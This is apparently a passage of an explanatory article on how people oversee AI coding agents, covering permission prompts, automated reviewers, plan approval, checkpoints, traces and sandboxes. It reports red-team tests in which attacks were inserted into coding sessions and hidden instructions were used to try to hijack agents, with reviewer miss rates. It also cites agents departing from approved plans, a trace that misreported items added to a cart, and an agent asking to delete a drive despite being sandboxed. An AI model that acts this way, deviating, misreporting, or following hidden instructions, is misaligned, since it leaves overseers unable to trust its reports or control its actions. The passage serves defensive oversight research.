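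Outside companies have tested later versions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, 7% isn't an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models when automated review was on. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, since on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

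Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests. Independent research is less favourable, at least for difficult cases. Yan cites AmPermBench, a stress test in which automated permission systems were given deliberately ambiguous user requests and missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

Software that judges a command only by its text faces the same difficulty as a human reader. In *Shall We Approve?*, these software reviewers blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Predicting a command's effects reduced harm but not the number of false blocks, while observing the actual effects reduced both. Caper, the paper's own software reviewer, blocked 1.0% of the harmless counterparts. People might also decide better if prompts described effects, but the experiment didn't include human approvers.

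An automated reviewer can include hard stops, which don't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user has asked for them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often these stops block legitimate work, which was the main problem with hard stops in the hospital trial.

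### Approving plans

A user can approve a plan for the whole task before the agent starts, instead of approving each command. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security* counts plans among the most informative things users can be asked to approve. A plan also appears once per task, so users have less opportunity to become habituated.

No study appears to have measured how many dangerous plans people catch. Even a sensible-looking plan can lead to a harmful command that it doesn't mention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That assumption fails when the agent misinterprets its own plan or departs from it.

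Approving a plan is therefore safer if the agent stops before departing from it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers who had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested wanted it to check with them before leaving the original plan, compared with 34% of the other developers.

### Checking at chosen steps

An agent can also pause at a few points during a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise existing agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. When something went wrong, participants typically went through the record from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps.

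The researchers used this pattern to calculate where checks would minimise the total time. As an invented example, suppose a task has 30 steps, each with a 3% chance of going wrong. The chance that every step is right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. With a single check at the end, an early mistake can spoil nearly all the work. With a check after every ten steps, a mistake means redoing at most ten steps, but the checks interrupt the user three times.

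In the main experiment, 48 people tried both the calculated checks and a single check at the end. Thirty-nine (81%) preferred the calculated checks, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them. The comparison doesn't show whether they are better than prompts for every action, or whether they help people catch dangerous actions more often.

Minimising time also assumes that the agent can redo a step that went wrong. A check after step ten comes too late if the agent deleted the only copy of a database at step four. The agent therefore has to pause before irreversible actions, even if this slows the task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted a check before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code. But many of the same developers approved some actions without close review, so people who want a check may not read it carefully.

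### Clearer records of an agent's actions

Most agents display a trace, a record of their reasoning and actions that users can check during or after a task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each to try to make traces more useful. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser.

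The first study showed that paying attention to a trace may not be enough, because the trace can be wrong. One participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent had answered a question correctly. They found the most errors with a summary that listed the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. A tidy account of the process may therefore lead people to trust wrong answers.

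The final study tested a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers reported differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 |

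Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they were wrong. With 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Participants checked answers after the agent had finished, so the results are more relevant to finding mistakes than to preventing damage.

Concrete information may work better than a summary. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data without close review. Careful developers may both inspect diffs and review requests closely, so the survey doesn't show that diffs make people more careful. Records also can't help people who never look at them, and only 20% of the respondents logged or audited agents' actions.

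### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do even when nobody is paying attention. It can also reduce the number of prompts, because the user can require approval only for actions outside the sandbox. But Anthropic says sandboxes take a lot of maintenance. The user has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

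The configuration matters especially because people are less cautious when they believe an agent is isolated. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is reasonable if the sandbox works, but if it has a gap, people may approve a dangerous action they would have questioned elsewhere. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive even though it was supposed to be confined.

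Developers who delegate more to agents don't seem to compensate with stronger safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy that developers gave agents in different activities with the developers' use of various safeguards, and found no significant link in any of the 110 comparisons. Greater autonomy was, however, often associated with less careful approval.

Backups and version control, which stores earlier copies of the code, can make some mistakes reversible. For reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing prompts that require an answer with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would interrupt people less, but Yan hasn't tested it. It also wouldn't suit actions that could leak data, because deleting the original message doesn't remove the copies.

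### Friction and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction at important moments and rotating the people who oversee agents, though neither remedy has been tested for agents. The experiments with forced-attention dialogs partly support adding friction. Rotation could reduce tiredness, but if habituation lasts for days or weeks, a short break may not fully restore attention.

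The paper also draws on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over more work, its human operator gets less practice and is less prepared to step in when the system fails. This complicates the prediction that fewer prompts are better. A developer who sees one prompt a week may not be habituated, but may no longer know the project well enough to recognise a dangerous command.
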